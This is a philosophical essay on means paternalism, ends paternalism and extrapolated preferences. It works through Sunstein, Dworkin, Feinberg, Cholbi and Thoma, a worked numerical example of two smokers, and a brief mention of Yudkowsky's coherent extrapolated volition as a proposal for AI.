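# Means paternalism, ends paternalism and extrapolated preferences

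## Paternalism, ends and extrapolated preferences

Paternalism means influencing or replacing a person's choice for her own good, because one doubts that her choice will serve it. Philosophers, lawyers and economists have long argued about when it is acceptable. Many of them think means paternalism, which accepts a person's goals and corrects how she pursues them, is much milder than ends paternalism, which overrides or replaces the goals themselves. It is less clear how to classify a helper who acts on what a person *would* want if she knew more and had thought about it for longer.

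Suppose Nora is on her way to a Saturday shift at work when she meets an old friend and asks him the way to the nearest subway station. He could do what she asks and point to the station on the corner. But he knows that no trains are running from it today, so he would serve her purpose better by sending her to the bus stop across the road. He also believes that she takes these shifts out of habit, and that if she spent a month thinking hard about her weekends, she would instead ask the way to the house of her father, who is old and lives an hour away. He could try to get her onto a bus to her father's house.

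Nora doesn't want to visit her father this morning. But if the friend is right, the visit is her own verdict, which she hasn't reached yet, and not simply his idea of a good Saturday. So is he correcting her means or replacing her ends? The answer matters. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2013), in *The Storrs Lectures*, holds that the objections to paternalism are weakest when it sticks to means and leaves people free to choose. The question also arises on a much larger scale. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, proposed that a powerful AI should take its direction from what people would want after improvements of this sort.

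### What counts as paternalism

According to Gerald Dworkin's *Paternalism* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one person acts paternalistically towards another when he interferes with her liberty or autonomy without her consent, and does so only because he believes it will improve her welfare or otherwise promote her interests, values or good.

Dworkin finds interference the hardest condition to define. Lies and threats of force count, but he also describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, and who leaves that child's share to a sibling with instructions to spend it in the child's interest. The child had no legal claim to the inheritance, so it is hard to say what liberty the father took away. The motive condition is also difficult to apply, because people usually act for several reasons at once. Grill (2012), in *Paternalism*, gives the example of a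 ban on drunk driving, which protects both the drunk driver and everyone else on the road. Some philosophers respond by calling reasons paternalistic instead of actions. On this view, the appeal to the driver's own good is paternalistic, whatever other reasons there are for the ban.

People can consent in advance to having their later wishes ignored. Odysseus ordered his sailors to tie him to the mast and to ignore whatever he told them once the Sirens began to sing. Grill notes that philosophers either deny that the sailors' refusal to untie him is paternalism or treat it as a special case, paternalism towards oneself. Odysseus actually consented, but Nora's friend has only hypothetical consent, the kind a person *would* give. Grill distinguishes this from actual consent and says that it is not consent in the strict sense.

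Sunstein's definition is broader. He ran the White House's regulatory office from 2009 to 2012 and writes about governments, though he grants that doctors, employers and teachers can be paternalists too. He considers a policy paternalistic when officials doubt that people's choices will promote their welfare and try to influence or alter those choices for people's own good. He decides against saying that paternalists "override" choices. A fine doesn't strictly override a choice, since a driver who would rather pay than buckle up can still do so. If fines count as paternalistic, gentler tools can too, and Sunstein sorts the tools by what they affect. Automatic enrolment changes the outcome for people who do nothing. A fine changes what people do and may not change their beliefs, whereas a factual campaign works through their beliefs. A graphic warning may affect their preferences directly.

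Automatic enrolment in a pension plan is a standard example of a *nudge*. Sunstein and the economist Richard Thaler use the word for a change in how options are presented that predictably steers choice without removing any option or adding a material cost. Employees who don't want the pension can opt out. Employers enrol people automatically because many never get round to signing up, and the same inertia then keeps them in the plan.

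Until recently, most philosophers would have denied that this is paternalism, since nobody loses an option. They took coercion, or at least some limit on freedom, to be part of the definition. Hausman (2018) recounts in *Efficacious and Ethical Public Paternalism* that several prominent writers have since dropped that requirement. One of them, Seana Shiffrin, thinks paternalism is distinctive because it substitutes one person's judgment for another's on a matter that is properly the other person's to decide. This can happen without coercion. In a case that Hausman adapts from her, a student called Martha refuses to help Mary with a maths problem because she thinks Mary will be better off working it out alone. Mary is as free as before, but Martha has put her own view of what is good for Mary in place of Mary's. An employer who sets a default because he thinks it best for his staff does something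 similar. Every option is still there, but his judgment settles the matter for anyone who never looks at the form.

Not everyone accepts this. Dworkin points out that a warning on a cigarette packet takes away nobody's liberty or autonomy, and suggests that "benevolence" would do as well as "paternalism" for what Thaler and Sunstein have in mind. Grill agrees that if nudges truly don't interfere, they aren't paternalism in the normal sense. This dispute is partly about vocabulary, and the broad sense is more useful for a case like Nora's. Her friend could get her to go without forcing her onto a bus, by describing the visit warmly and the shift drearily.

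The word "paternalism" can be stretched too far, however. Thaler has written that, in his usage, someone who gives a stranger accurate directions to the nearest subway station is a paternalist, because he is helping her achieve her own goal. Hausman objects that this makes it a mystery why anyone ever had qualms about paternalism. It also leaves out some of the clearest cases, such as doctors who save an unconscious Jehovah's Witness with a blood transfusion that his religion forbids. Sunstein's account seems more sensible. He doesn't count plain, accurate information as paternalistic, because it informs a choice and exerts no separate influence on it. So Nora's friend isn't a paternalist if he just tells her that the trains aren't running, but he is one, though only about means, if he keeps quiet about the trains and walks her to the bus stop because he doesn't trust her to find another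 route.

### Ends, instrumental preferences and rankings

An *end* is something a person wants for its own sake, together with the weight she gives it against other such things. Dworkin imagines a motorcyclist who would rather feel the wind in his hair than be safer. He presumably cares about safety too, but less than he cares about the wind. People who make him wear a helmet because they think his priorities are wrong are interfering with his ends. Dworkin calls this "strong" paternalism. His "weak" paternalist interferes only when people choose means that are likely to defeat their own ends, so his distinction is the same as the one between ends and means paternalism. Le Grand and New, whom Hausman quotes, also count "the balance between these ends" among the things that a means paternalist has to take as given.

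Most of what people want on a given day they want for the sake of something else. Nora has no particular love of subway stations. Her wish to find one is an *instrumental preference*, which rests on an end and on a belief about what will serve it. Economists build the same structure into their models of choice. In their accounts, as Hausman (2023), in *Subjective total comparative evaluations*, describes them, preferences among actions depend on preferences over the possible consequences and on beliefs about how probable those consequences are. The usual way to write this down is as a weighted sum:

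value of an action = sum over its possible consequences of (probability of the consequence × value of the consequence)

Say that Nora gives arriving on time a value of 1 and arriving late a value of 0, and that she thinks she has a 90% chance of being on time by subway and a 60% chance by bus. The subway then scores 0.9 and the bus 0.6, so she asks for the subway. Once she hears about the trains, the subway drops to 0 and the bus wins. Her preference between the two has flipped, while the value she puts on being on time hasn't moved at all. (For simplicity her end is just to be punctual. Her real reasons for going to work surely run deeper.)

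Economists also mean something more demanding by "preference" than most people do. In ordinary speech, someone on a diet can prefer the cake but order the fruit. In the economist's sense, as Hausman reconstructs it, a preference is an all-things-considered ranking, which compares alternatives in light of everything the person regards as relevant to the choice, including moral commitments. If the dieter orders the fruit knowing that she could have had the cake, she prefers the fruit. The ranking does not have to follow self-interest. Hausman's example is Abigail, who prefers that the Republicans regain a majority in the Senate although she is rightly convinced that it will not affect her own interests.

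Nobody has a complete and consistent ranking of everything. Hausman treats the idea as an idealisation that works tolerably well when there are few alternatives, as when someone is choosing between a handful of cars. Angner (2018), in *What Preferences Really Are*, rejects the account and denies that economists need an explicit definition of this kind. The idea of an overall ranking is still useful because it brings out a difficulty for Nora's friend. When someone's ranking of possible actions changes, we can't tell why from the change alone. If Nora ranks the visit above the shift after her month of thinking, she may have learned a fact, such as how lonely her father is. Or she may have learned nothing new, but come to give her family more weight against her wages.

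### Two meanings of "soft" and "hard"

Writers on paternalism use "soft" and "hard" for two different distinctions, so readers can easily mistake which one an author means.

Sunstein calls paternalism soft when it imposes little or no cost on the chooser and hard when it imposes a large one, with a continuum between. A prison sentence for smoking marijuana is near the hard end, and a default rule is near the soft end. Psychic costs count too, so a warning label is closer to the hard end if it is upsetting enough. When Sunstein wants a sharp line, he counts paternalism as hard only if it imposes material costs, which makes warnings soft. Nudges are soft under either definition.

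Joel Feinberg, writing earlier about the limits of the criminal law, asked instead whether the person's choice was voluntary. As Arneson explains in *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* (2005), hard paternalism in Feinberg's sense protects competent adults from the harmful consequences even of their fully voluntary choices. Soft paternalism protects them only from choices that fall short of voluntary, or restrains them long enough to find out whether the choice is voluntary. In John Stuart Mill's classic example, a man is about to step onto a damaged bridge and nobody can make him understand the danger. A soft paternalist may grab him, but if it turns out that he knows about the danger and wants to cross anyway, she has to let him go.

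For Feinberg, a choice can be less than fully voluntary because someone forced it, because it rests on a factual mistake that matters to the decision, or because the person was in no emotional state to think clearly, reasoned badly, or hardly considered it. The graver and less reversible the threatened harm, the more voluntary the choice has to be before others must leave it alone.

The same act can be soft paternalism by Feinberg's distinction and hard by Sunstein's, or the reverse. Locking up a man for the night because he is too drunk to know what he is doing and might hurt himself is soft for Feinberg but fairly hard for Sunstein. If a cafeteria manager puts the cake at the back to protect a customer who knows the risks of eating it and has decided that she wants it, that is soft for Sunstein. For Feinberg it would be hard, if it counts as paternalism at all.

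Feinberg's test also concerns only the choice as the person makes it. Arneson illustrates this with young adults who take up smoking because it fits their image of themselves, and who know that older people tend to regret having started. If their choice is voluntary enough, the regret they will probably feel later is no soft-paternalist reason for a ban. On this view the present self has authority over the future one. Nora's friend appeals to a later, more thoughtful Nora, but that alone doesn't make him a soft paternalist in Feinberg's sense. He would have to show that something is wrong with the way she is choosing now.

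### What a person would want

An *extrapolated preference* is what a person would want after specified improvements in her knowledge, reasoning or character. Her *idealised self* is the imagined person with those improvements. The notion comes mainly from moral philosophy and from Yudkowsky's proposal for AI. Some moral theories identify what is good for a person with what she would want for herself if she had full information. Yudkowsky begins with Fred, who wants a diamond and asks for box A, not knowing that the diamond is in box B. Fred's decision is for box A, but his "volition", in Yudkowsky's term, is for box B, so a helper who gives him box A hasn't really helped him. Coherent extrapolated volition (CEV) applies this idea to humanity as a whole. The AI would start from the wishes people would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and were more the people they wished they were.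 The debate about nudges uses a similar idea. Riccardo Rebonato, a critic whose definition Sunstein quotes, describes nudging as steering a person towards the choices she would make with unlimited time and information and the analytic abilities of a perfectly rational decision-maker. How far an idealised self is from the actual person depends on which improvements are imagined. Fred needs one fact and wants the diamond just as much after he learns it, while Nora needs a month of thinking about how she lives and may end up wanting different things.

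## Means paternalism and why it is thought milder

Sunstein's model of means paternalism is a GPS. The driver picks the destination and the GPS shows her a route. She can ignore it, though she may well get lost. Ends paternalists try to influence people's goals as well. They might think that a long life matters most, and steer people towards one even when those people think they have good reasons to take risks.

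Sunstein also imagines a GPS that forces the car to take the best route, as a test case for hard paternalism about means. He has reservations about the idea, because a driver might prefer a slower road for its scenery or out of nostalgia. Governments already do something similar when they set fuel-economy standards, which push manufacturers to sell more efficient cars than buyers ask for. These rules also cut pollution, but Sunstein says most of the benefit of the recent American ones comes from what drivers save on fuel. To that extent, the rules protect buyers from their own choices. They can still be consistent with buyers' ends, if buyers want a car that costs little overall and just don't give much thought to fuel.

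Sunstein combines this distinction with the one between soft and hard paternalism, and gives an example of each combination:

| | Means paternalism | Ends paternalism |
|---|---|---|
| **Soft paternalism** | Fuel-economy labels | Automatic enrolment in a particular political party |
| **Hard paternalism** | Fuel-economy standards | Criminal ban on same-sex relations |

How easy an intervention is to resist is a separate question from whose goal it serves. If a government enrolled people in a political party by default, anyone who objected could easily leave, so the paternalism would be soft, but the government would still be tampering with people's political commitments. A fuel-economy standard is hard paternalism because it limits what people can buy, but it serves a goal they already have. Sunstein would have governments keep to soft means paternalism unless there is strong evidence for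 going further. If they do go further, he would prefer hard means paternalism to soft ends paternalism.

People who call nudges mild often don't say whether they mean that nudges are soft or that they serve people's own ends. Automatic pension enrolment is soft, and its defenders think it also serves the employee's own ends. Few employees complain about it, but this may be because it is soft, so the lack of complaints is weak evidence about means paternalism itself.

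### Weak paternalism, reasoning failure and coercion

Dworkin calls means paternalism "weak" and ends paternalism "strong". *What Exactly (if Anything) Is Wrong with Paternalism Towards Children?* (Drerup 2017) illustrates the distinction with a woman who plans to get rich by putting all her money into the lottery. A weak paternalist interferes because the plan won't work, while a strong paternalist may interfere because he doesn't think getting rich is a reasonable aim in life. Both might hide her bank card, but the weak paternalist would give it back if the odds were good.

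The policy scholars Julian Le Grand and Bill New define paternalism as a response to mistakes that a government expects people to make. According to Engelen's summary of their book in *Paternalism Revisited* (2018), a government is paternalistic when it judges that someone will suffer from a *reasoning failure* and so won't make the right choice without help. People may misjudge probabilities, fail to imagine how things could be different, lack the willpower to do what they have decided to do, or be too optimistic about themselves. Le Grand and New want governments to step in only when such a failure affects people's choice of means, and only when the government could do better. They propose, for example, requiring smokers to buy a permit every year.

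If taken strictly, this position has an uncomfortable consequence. Engelen goes back to Mill's man on the damaged bridge. If the man wants to reach the other side safely, a means paternalist will warn him or even hold him back. If he has come to the bridge to kill himself, there is nothing wrong with his choice of means, and a means paternalist has to leave him alone. Only an ends paternalist has grounds to stop him. (Someone could reply that people in that state of mind are often not choosing voluntarily in Feinberg's sense, but that is a different reason for stepping in.)

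The philosopher Sarah Conly also accepts people's ends, but she would force people to take better means to them. *Against Autonomy* (Conly 2013) proposes that governments ban cigarettes and trans fats, make restaurants serve smaller portions, require people to save more and limit how much they can borrow. Her starting point is a man about to drink antifreeze because he mistakes it for a sports drink. She would grab his arm even if he refused to believe her, and she thinks many ordinary choices are like his. Warnings don't help enough, because people can know the facts about smoking without grasping them vividly. About 20% of American adults still smoked when she was writing, and she thinks most of them probably wished they didn't. Her only test for a paternalistic law is whether it gives people more than it takes away, counting the psychological burden of being forced. She sees no clear boundary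 between a ban and a tax that prices smokers out of the market, and she doubts that anyone can say in neutral terms when a person counts as informed.

Conly's bans show that a paternalist can accept people's ends and still use coercion. Suppose that most smokers wish they could stop, but a minority know the risks and think the pleasure is worth it. A ban is then hard means paternalism toward the majority but hard ends paternalism toward the minority, because it overrides the weight they give to pleasure against health. A nudge avoids this difficulty because it lets the minority opt out, which a ban does not.

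### The argument for mildness

When Nora's friend sends her to the bus stop, he succeeds if she gets to work on time, which she can judge as well as he can. If he instead sends her to her father's house because *he* thinks family matters more than wages, she might end up where he wanted her and still be worse off by her own standard. The case for means paternalism starts from the fact that the means paternalist judges success by the person's own standard, so he isn't imposing foreign values on her.

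The argument also needs the claim that Nora has more authority over her ends than over bus routes, since otherwise it wouldn't matter much that the friend leaves her ends alone. Le Grand and New give one reason to think she does. Psychologists can show that somebody has misjudged a probability, because logic gives them a standard that doesn't depend on their own tastes. Le Grand and New say that no such experimental evidence shows where people have the wrong ends. So other people may well know better than Nora which route is quicker, but they have no comparable way of finding out that she cares too much about her wages.

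If both claims are right, the means paternalist overrules people only where those people have less authority, and for the sake of things they care about. In *Why Paternalism Is Your Friend*, Sunstein thinks it obvious that ends paternalism raises more serious objections, since means paternalism should leave people with what they actually want.

Sunstein says in his lectures that the argument for seeing means paternalism as milder will mean little to someone who thinks that a life goes well only if it is pure, or obedient to God. For that person, ends paternalism is as legitimate as means paternalism, and possibly more urgent. Sunstein thinks that there are many kinds of good life and that individuals usually know best which one suits them, but he acknowledges that many others doubt this. The point about evidence won't persuade them either, because people could have mistaken ends that no experiment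 has identified.

It is also unclear how often governments leave ends alone. Engelen objects that the policies Le Grand and New defend as means paternalism often look more like ends paternalism. For example, they support subsidies for opera, and he thinks the more natural reason for these is that developing a taste for culture is good for people. If someone has no wish to hear opera, a cheap ticket does not obviously serve any of her ends.

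### Cholbi's three powers

Le Grand and New's reason for the ranking depends on what governments can find out, but the philosopher Michael Cholbi gives one that doesn't. His *Paternalism and our Rational Powers* (2016) argues that paternalism is wrong because the paternalist substitutes his judgment for another person's and treats her as less competent than he is, and that how wrong it is depends on which part of her practical reasoning he takes over. Cholbi divides this reasoning into three powers. Through *recognition*, a person sees something as worth considering. Through *discrimination*, she weighs the things she recognises and settles on some of them. Through *satisfaction*, she carries out what she has settled on.

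Cholbi's example is a recovered alcoholic who wants to keep her grown-up son from drinking. She could try to stop him from ever thinking of alcohol as an option by eating with him only at restaurants that don't serve it, changing the channel during the advertisements and getting in the way of his friendships with people who drink. This interferes with recognition. She could also exaggerate the dangers so that he decides against drinking, which interferes with discrimination. If he has already decided not to drink, she could lie to him about whether a hard-drinking friend has called to invite him to the bar, which interferes only with satisfaction. Cholbi deliberately makes all of these cases involve deception, so that they differ only in what the mother takes over.

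He ranks the censorship as the worst, then the exaggeration, then the lie about the call, partly because some of the powers govern others. If the mother controls what her son can consider, she also shapes what he weighs and does, but if she hides the call, his own plan stays in place. How to stay out of the bar is also not a very personal matter, since anyone with the same aim and circumstances would face much the same choice. His last reason is that the censoring mother doesn't trust her son even to think about alcohol, whereas the mother who hides the call trusts him to decide and only doubts that he will stick to his decision.

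Means paternalists usually interfere with satisfaction, while ends paternalists are more willing to interfere with recognition or discrimination. Cholbi concludes that ends paternalism is usually worse, which means it also needs a stronger justification. A benefit large enough to justify the lie about the call might not justify the censorship.

He applies this ranking only to interferences with the same end. Someone might mind interference with how she gets to the church of her choice much more than interference with whether she wants a particular brand of pasta. The ranking also covers only what is wrong with an act *as paternalism*. Tying a woman to a chair to keep her from a dessert interferes only with satisfaction, while misleading her about how good it tastes interferes with discrimination, but tying her up may still be worse overall.

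Cholbi's ranking differs from the distinction between means and ends in another way. He calls any option that a person finds worth considering an "end", so drinking is an end for the son even if he would drink only to relax. On the narrower definition used so far, an end is something wanted for its own sake, and the mother's exaggeration may leave her son's ends unchanged. He still wants to relax and to stay healthy as much as he did before, but he now has false beliefs about what alcohol will do to him. Cholbi gives a good reason to think that tampering with how someone deliberates is worse than tampering with how she carries out her decision. But people also deliberate about means, so his reason doesn't show that every correction of means is mild.

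Conly would probably ask why anybody should defer to reasoning they know is faulty. Cholbi answers that respect for someone's will can't depend on her always using it well. Anyone who reasons can reason badly, so if we respected only flawless reasoning, we would respect nobody. He thinks that once a person meets some minimum of competence, others should set aside part of what they know about her lapses, much as a judge has to set aside hearsay. If he is right, Nora's authority over her ends doesn't depend on her being the best judge of them, but for the same reason she also has some authority over her means. Cholbi accepts this and regards the lie about the phone call as a wrong too, though a smaller one.

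### When officials get the means wrong

Correcting a person's means helps her only if the person correcting them is right. Sunstein grants that officials can be wrong about both people's ends and the best way to achieve them. Officials know less about a person's circumstances than she does, and lobbies put pressure on them. They are also prone to the same errors as everyone else. For example, a recent disaster can make them overrate a risk, just as it can make the public overrate it. He says that every bias found in individuals has a match in the public sphere, and that this is a reason for caution about means paternalism as well as ends paternalism.

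Even a well-informed official can go wrong if people differ. Suppose a fuel-economy rule adds $1,500 to the price of a car. A saleswoman who drives all week saves $3,000 on fuel over the life of the car, while her neighbour, who drives only on Sundays, saves $500. Both want the cheapest car overall. The rule leaves her $1,500 better off and him $1,000 worse off, even though the officials accepted his goal. He can at least use his receipts to show that the rule has failed by his own standard, which the officials share. His receipts couldn't show that the rule had failed by the officials' standard if they had decided that he ought to care about something other than money.

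Sunstein replies that whether officials do worse than the people they are trying to help is an empirical question, and that the answer will vary from case to case. People do make costly mistakes about what they will enjoy, such as buying an expensive car that they soon get used to. He also cites the economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan, who found that cigarette taxes appear to make smokers happier, although one would normally expect a price increase to leave buyers worse off. Sunstein warns that smoking is unusual, partly because it is addictive. Still, the finding suggests that a fairly hard intervention can sometimes serve people better than their own choices do, if their goal is happiness.

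He also points out that government agencies employ specialists to calculate consequences, and that officials could fit default rules to people's individual circumstances. The Sunday driver can also ignore a nudge. This is a good reply, but it is a defence of *soft* paternalism. Someone whom the government had enrolled in a political party could opt out too. The risk of official error is therefore a reason for governments to keep paternalism soft, but it doesn't do much to show that correcting means is milder than correcting ends.

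### Waldron's objection from dignity

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron reviewed Sunstein's book *Why Nudge?* for The New York Review of Books. He describes a world run by nudgers in which anyone who orders a soda automatically gets a medium cup and has to make an extra effort to get a large one. Even if the customer wants to drink less soda, so that the cup serves her own end, Waldron would still object on grounds of dignity, because the nudger has noticed that she orders without thinking and has made use of it. The New Republic quotes his wish to be "made a better chooser" instead of having somebody on high take advantage of his thoughtlessness, even for his own benefit.

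Sunstein discusses a related worry in his lectures. People learn from their mistakes, and they may never learn how to choose a pension plan if their employer enrolls them in one by default. Those who care about learning might prefer that employers require their staff to choose.

One answer is that nobody could become a good chooser of everything. Sunstein notes that other people already make most of the decisions that affect us. We don't work out for ourselves how to make a car safe or which antibiotics should be on the market, and we would be overwhelmed if we had to. He thinks a good default can even increase people's autonomy by leaving them more time for what they care about. In a blog post, *Waldron, Sunstein, and nudge paternalism*, the philosopher Joseph Heath complains that Sunstein's published response to Waldron's review was too tepid. Heath calls Waldron's position "Enlightenment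 1.0", a way of thinking he wrote a book to argue against.

Sunstein also observes that employees rarely complain that automatic enrolment insults their autonomy. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because defaults work best on people who aren't paying attention, and those people are the least likely to complain.

Some means paternalism escapes Waldron's objection because it makes people more attentive, which is close to what he asks for, instead of exploiting their inattention. Sunstein describes a field experiment in which text reminders that a loan payment was due had as much effect on repayment as a 25% cut in the interest rate. In another study, people who answered survey questions about overdraft fees were less likely to incur one in the following month, and those who took several surveys paid fewer fees for as long as two years.

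Means paternalism is still milder than ends paternalism despite Waldron's objection, because an official who uses people's thoughtlessness to change their ends treats them with the same disrespect and also imposes his own goals. But the objection shows that someone can accept all of a person's ends and still fail to respect her. It also gives a means paternalist a reason to choose a reminder over a default when both are available.

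### Whose standard do paternalists use?

A means paternalist, by definition, goes by the other person's standard. In *What Motivates Paternalism?*, Ambuehl, Bernheim and Ockenfels (2021) tested in the laboratory whether people who interfere for someone else's good actually do this. They made some subjects "choice architects", who decided which options another subject, the "chooser", would have. The options were payments at different dates, such as a small sum early or a larger one later. Although architects could also give advice, they often removed the impatient options, and they believed that this made the choosers better off.

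This could still be means paternalism. Many economists think that people who take a small sum today are often giving in to temptation, against their own longer-term plans. On that view, an architect who removes the tempting option helps the chooser do what she really wants. But this explanation works only when some of the money is available immediately. If the earliest payment is weeks away, there is no immediate temptation, and a chooser who still prefers the earlier sum may simply care more about having money sooner. Architects removed the impatient options in those cases too, which went against the criteria behavioural economists usually use to decide when a choice is a mistake.

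*Projective Paternalism* (2019), an earlier version of the paper, sets out three possible motives. An architect might act like a well-informed planner and correct only real mistakes. She might instead project her own weaknesses onto others, and remove the options that she wishes she could resist herself. Or she might project her ideals, and try to bring other people's choices into line with what she aspires to, for example by making them patient because she thinks of patience as a virtue. This last motive explained the interventions best.

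The subjects divided modest payments in a laboratory, and officials who have to justify a rule in public may behave differently. But the subjects' choices predicted which real paternalistic policies they supported, so the pattern probably isn't confined to the experiment.

The result weakens the assumption that paternalists can tell whether they are following the chooser's standard. It does not change the definition of means paternalism, and an intervention that does follow that standard is as mild as before. The architects sincerely believed that they were helping, but they were mostly replacing the chooser's weighting of sooner against later with their own. If the definition of an end includes such weights, that is ends paternalism. They could easily have described it as a correction of means by saying that the choosers were only being impatient. Nora's friend could make the same error.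 If his forecast of what she would want after a month's reflection matches what he already wants for her, he has some reason to distrust it.

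## Where the line between means and ends blurs

The choice architects could easily have called their interference a correction of means, because it is often unclear what a person's ends are. Sunstein relies on the distinction between means and ends but also calls it "troubled". Some of the trouble arises when people change their minds about what matters, but the line can be hard to draw even for someone whose values don't change.

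### How general is an end?

Whether paternalism concerns means or ends can depend on how generally one describes the end. Sunstein gives two extreme cases. If a person's end is "for life to go well", every paternalist can claim to be helping her achieve it, including one who enrols her in a political party. If her end is to smoke this cigarette right now, anyone who keeps it from her is opposing her end, and at that level of detail there may be no such thing as means paternalism.

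Defining an end as something wanted for its own sake resolves most of this difficulty. Most smokers want a cigarette for the pleasure or the relief from craving, and would lose interest if cigarettes provided neither. So a smoker's wish for a cigarette is mostly an instrumental preference, and she can be wrong about what the cigarette will do for her.

Another problem is that the phrase "for life to go well" doesn't specify who decides what going well consists of. Sunstein separates welfare as the chooser sees it from welfare as the paternalist sees it. The chooser's version covers whatever she thinks would make her life go well, which might be obedience to God or eating a lot of rich food. Serving her welfare in that sense requires accepting her particular ends and the weights she gives them. Every intervention counts as a means only if the paternalist gets to decide what going well consists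 of.

Descriptions between these extremes cause more trouble in practice. In 2012 Mayor Michael Bloomberg moved to ban the sale of sodas larger than sixteen ounces in certain places in New York to reduce obesity. Nearly all the customers presumably wanted to be healthy, so in one sense he was serving one of their ends. But some may have wanted the soda more. Almost any intervention serves something a person wants, so the definition of an end has to include how much weight the person gives it.

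In a 1971 essay, Dworkin considered whether paternalists could rely on goods like health, which people need to pursue almost any other aim. He saw that this isn't enough, because such goods compete with others. A Christian Scientist may care more about keeping impure substances out of his body than about staying alive. Nora's friend faces the same problem. Visiting her father would serve one of Nora's ends, since she cares about her family, but that isn't enough if she currently gives more weight to her wages.

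### Means that people value for themselves

A driver who takes the coast road to her sister's house may know that the motorway is faster. The road is a means of getting there, but she also wants the view for its own sake. A GPS that forced her onto the motorway would be correcting a mistake she hadn't made. Even accurate information can spoil something a person wants for its own sake. Sunstein notes that people who love high-calorie food might hate calorie labels, because the labels make the food less enjoyable.

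One remedy is to describe the consequences of each choice more fully. Suppose the driver values arriving half an hour earlier at 5 and seeing the sea at 8. The coast road is then the better choice for her, and it seems like a mistake only to someone who considers travel time alone.

The philosopher Johanna Thoma (2023), in *Merely Means Paternalist?*, doubts that this remedy is much use to officials. She is writing about economists who want to correct people's choices under risk. They usually describe outcomes simply, often as sums of money gained or lost, and have no reliable way to tell what this leaves out. For example, some people enjoy the thrill of a gamble and others dread the uncertainty, so they are reacting to the gamble itself as well as its prizes.

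Thoma imagines two people who make the same choices. One cares only about the money, while the other also cares, for its own sake, about her chance of avoiding any loss. An economist couldn't tell from their choices which was which. If he steered both towards more money on average, he might help the first get what she wants, but he would disregard one of the second person's ends.

### A test with two smokers

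The weighted sum that describes Nora's choice between the subway and the bus can also make the distinction more precise. A person picks the action whose possible outcomes have the highest total of probability times value. Replacing their mistaken probabilities with accurate ones corrects their means, while changing the values alters their ends.

Ruth and Tom both smoke. (All the numbers here are invented.) Each gets a benefit of 10 from smoking and believes it carries a 10% risk of serious illness, when the real risk is 30%. They differ only in how bad they think the illness would be. Ruth puts the harm at 50 and Tom puts it at 20.

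| | Ruth | Tom |
|---|---|---|
| **Benefit of smoking** | 10 | 10 |
| **Weight of the illness** | 50 | 20 |
| **Expected harm at the 10% they believe in** | 5 | 2 |
| **Expected harm at the true 30%** | 15 | 6 |
| **Choice once informed** | Stops | Carries on |

Both of them smoke now because the benefit of 10 is greater than an expected harm of 5 or 2. If they learn the true risk, Ruth will stop because her expected harm will be 15, but Tom will carry on because his will be only 6.

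Suppose the government makes shops keep cigarettes out of sight, so customers have to ask for them (one of the anti-smoking measures that Sunstein lists), and Ruth and Tom both stop smoking as a result. Neither has learned anything about the risk or come to care more about illness. To classify the rule, one therefore has to compare what they do now with what they would do if they had accurate beliefs and kept their own values. Ruth would stop, so for her the rule is means paternalism, and it leaves her 5 better off by her own standard. Tom would carry on smoking, so for him the same rule, made by the same officials with the same intention, is ends paternalism. It overrides the weight he gives to pleasure against health and leaves him 4 worse off by his own standard.

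It also matters that the new probabilities are accurate. A campaign could get Tom to stop by convincing him that the risk was 60%, since 60% of 20 is 12. This would change only his probabilities, but it would override his ends as much as hiding his cigarettes does, because he wouldn't stop if he knew the facts.

According to Thoma, a policymaker can defend an intervention as merely means paternalist only if she has a reliable way of finding out the person's ends and is confident that she can judge the means better than the person can. The officials in this example easily meet the second condition, because they know the true risk. The first is much harder to meet. With these numbers, anyone who weighs the illness at more than about 33 would stop smoking once informed, and anyone who weighs it at less would carry on. But people who believe the risk is 10% will smoke as long as they weigh the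 illness at less than 100. When officials see Ruth and Tom smoking, they can infer only that both weights are below 100.

The test also depends on what the values stand for. Thoma gives the example of Cookie Monster, who values every cookie equally, however many he has already had, but doesn't like taking chances. Suppose he prefers four cookies for certain to a coin toss for ten or none. The toss yields five on average, so an official who multiplied probabilities by cookies would "correct" him into gambling. Thoma argues that caution like this can be a rational way of pursuing one's ends. Overruling it would impose a different means that serves his ends no better. Economists can represent his caution by giving each extra cookie a smaller value, but then the values no longer measure only how much he wants cookies. If officials use the test, they should therefore take a person's attitude to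 risk as given, along with her ends.

### Scoccia's charge against health nudges

Thaler and Sunstein say that their nudges make people better off "as judged by themselves". The philosopher Danny Scoccia, in *Paternalisms and Nudges* (2018), argues that this can't be true of nudges aimed at behaviour like smoking and overeating. Libertarian critics had already objected that such behaviour is often rational, and that the nudges would impose ends that people reject. Scoccia finds it hard to say whether the behaviour is rational, but he agrees that Thaler and Sunstein don't take people's true preferences seriously. He concludes that the only way to defend the nudges is as a "prudential" paternalism, which doesn't defer to people's own ends and, given what many people want, will often be ends paternalism.

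Health nudges suit people like Ruth, but Scoccia objects that many people are like Tom. Motorcyclists differ in the same way. A rider who prefers the wind in his hair to his safety is like Tom, but Dworkin pointed out in 1971 that a rider without a helmet may instead underestimate the chance of a crash, in which case a helmet law would correct his means. A reviewer of Conly's book for the Future of Freedom Foundation, a libertarian group, suggests that people who don't save for retirement may have decided to live fast and die young, and that mountain climbers and racing drivers may think an intense life is better than a long one.

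A defender of nudges could reply that some weights are themselves mistakes. Dworkin discusses a man who knows the statistics about car accidents and still says that fastening a seat belt is too much bother. If the man is otherwise much like everyone else and doesn't enjoy danger, Dworkin is inclined to call his weighting irrational and expects it to be inconsistent with the man's other plans. Dworkin adds that after a serious accident the man would admit that the inconvenience hadn't been so bad.

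The point about inconsistency is reasonable, because a man who takes great care over every other small risk has probably misjudged how much the bother matters to him. The point about the accident is weaker. Before the accident, the man was comparing the bother with a small chance of injury, but afterwards he is comparing it with an injury he actually has. If Tom falls ill, he too will say that the illness is worse than the smoking was good, but he thought so all along, since he weighed them at 20 and 10. His regret would be evidence of a mistake only if he now weighed the illness at more than 33. (Even then, the illness might have changed his values, which is a different matter from showing that he had them wrong.)

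A better reply is that officials often don't need to know who is like Ruth and who is like Tom. If they publish the true risk and people believe it, Ruth will stop smoking and Tom will carry on. Some other nudges can have a similar effect. Suppose that before they learn the true risk, Ruth values smoking at 5 and Tom values it at 8, after each subtracts the harm they expect. If having to ask for cigarettes is a nuisance that both rate at 6, Ruth will give up smoking and Tom will ask.

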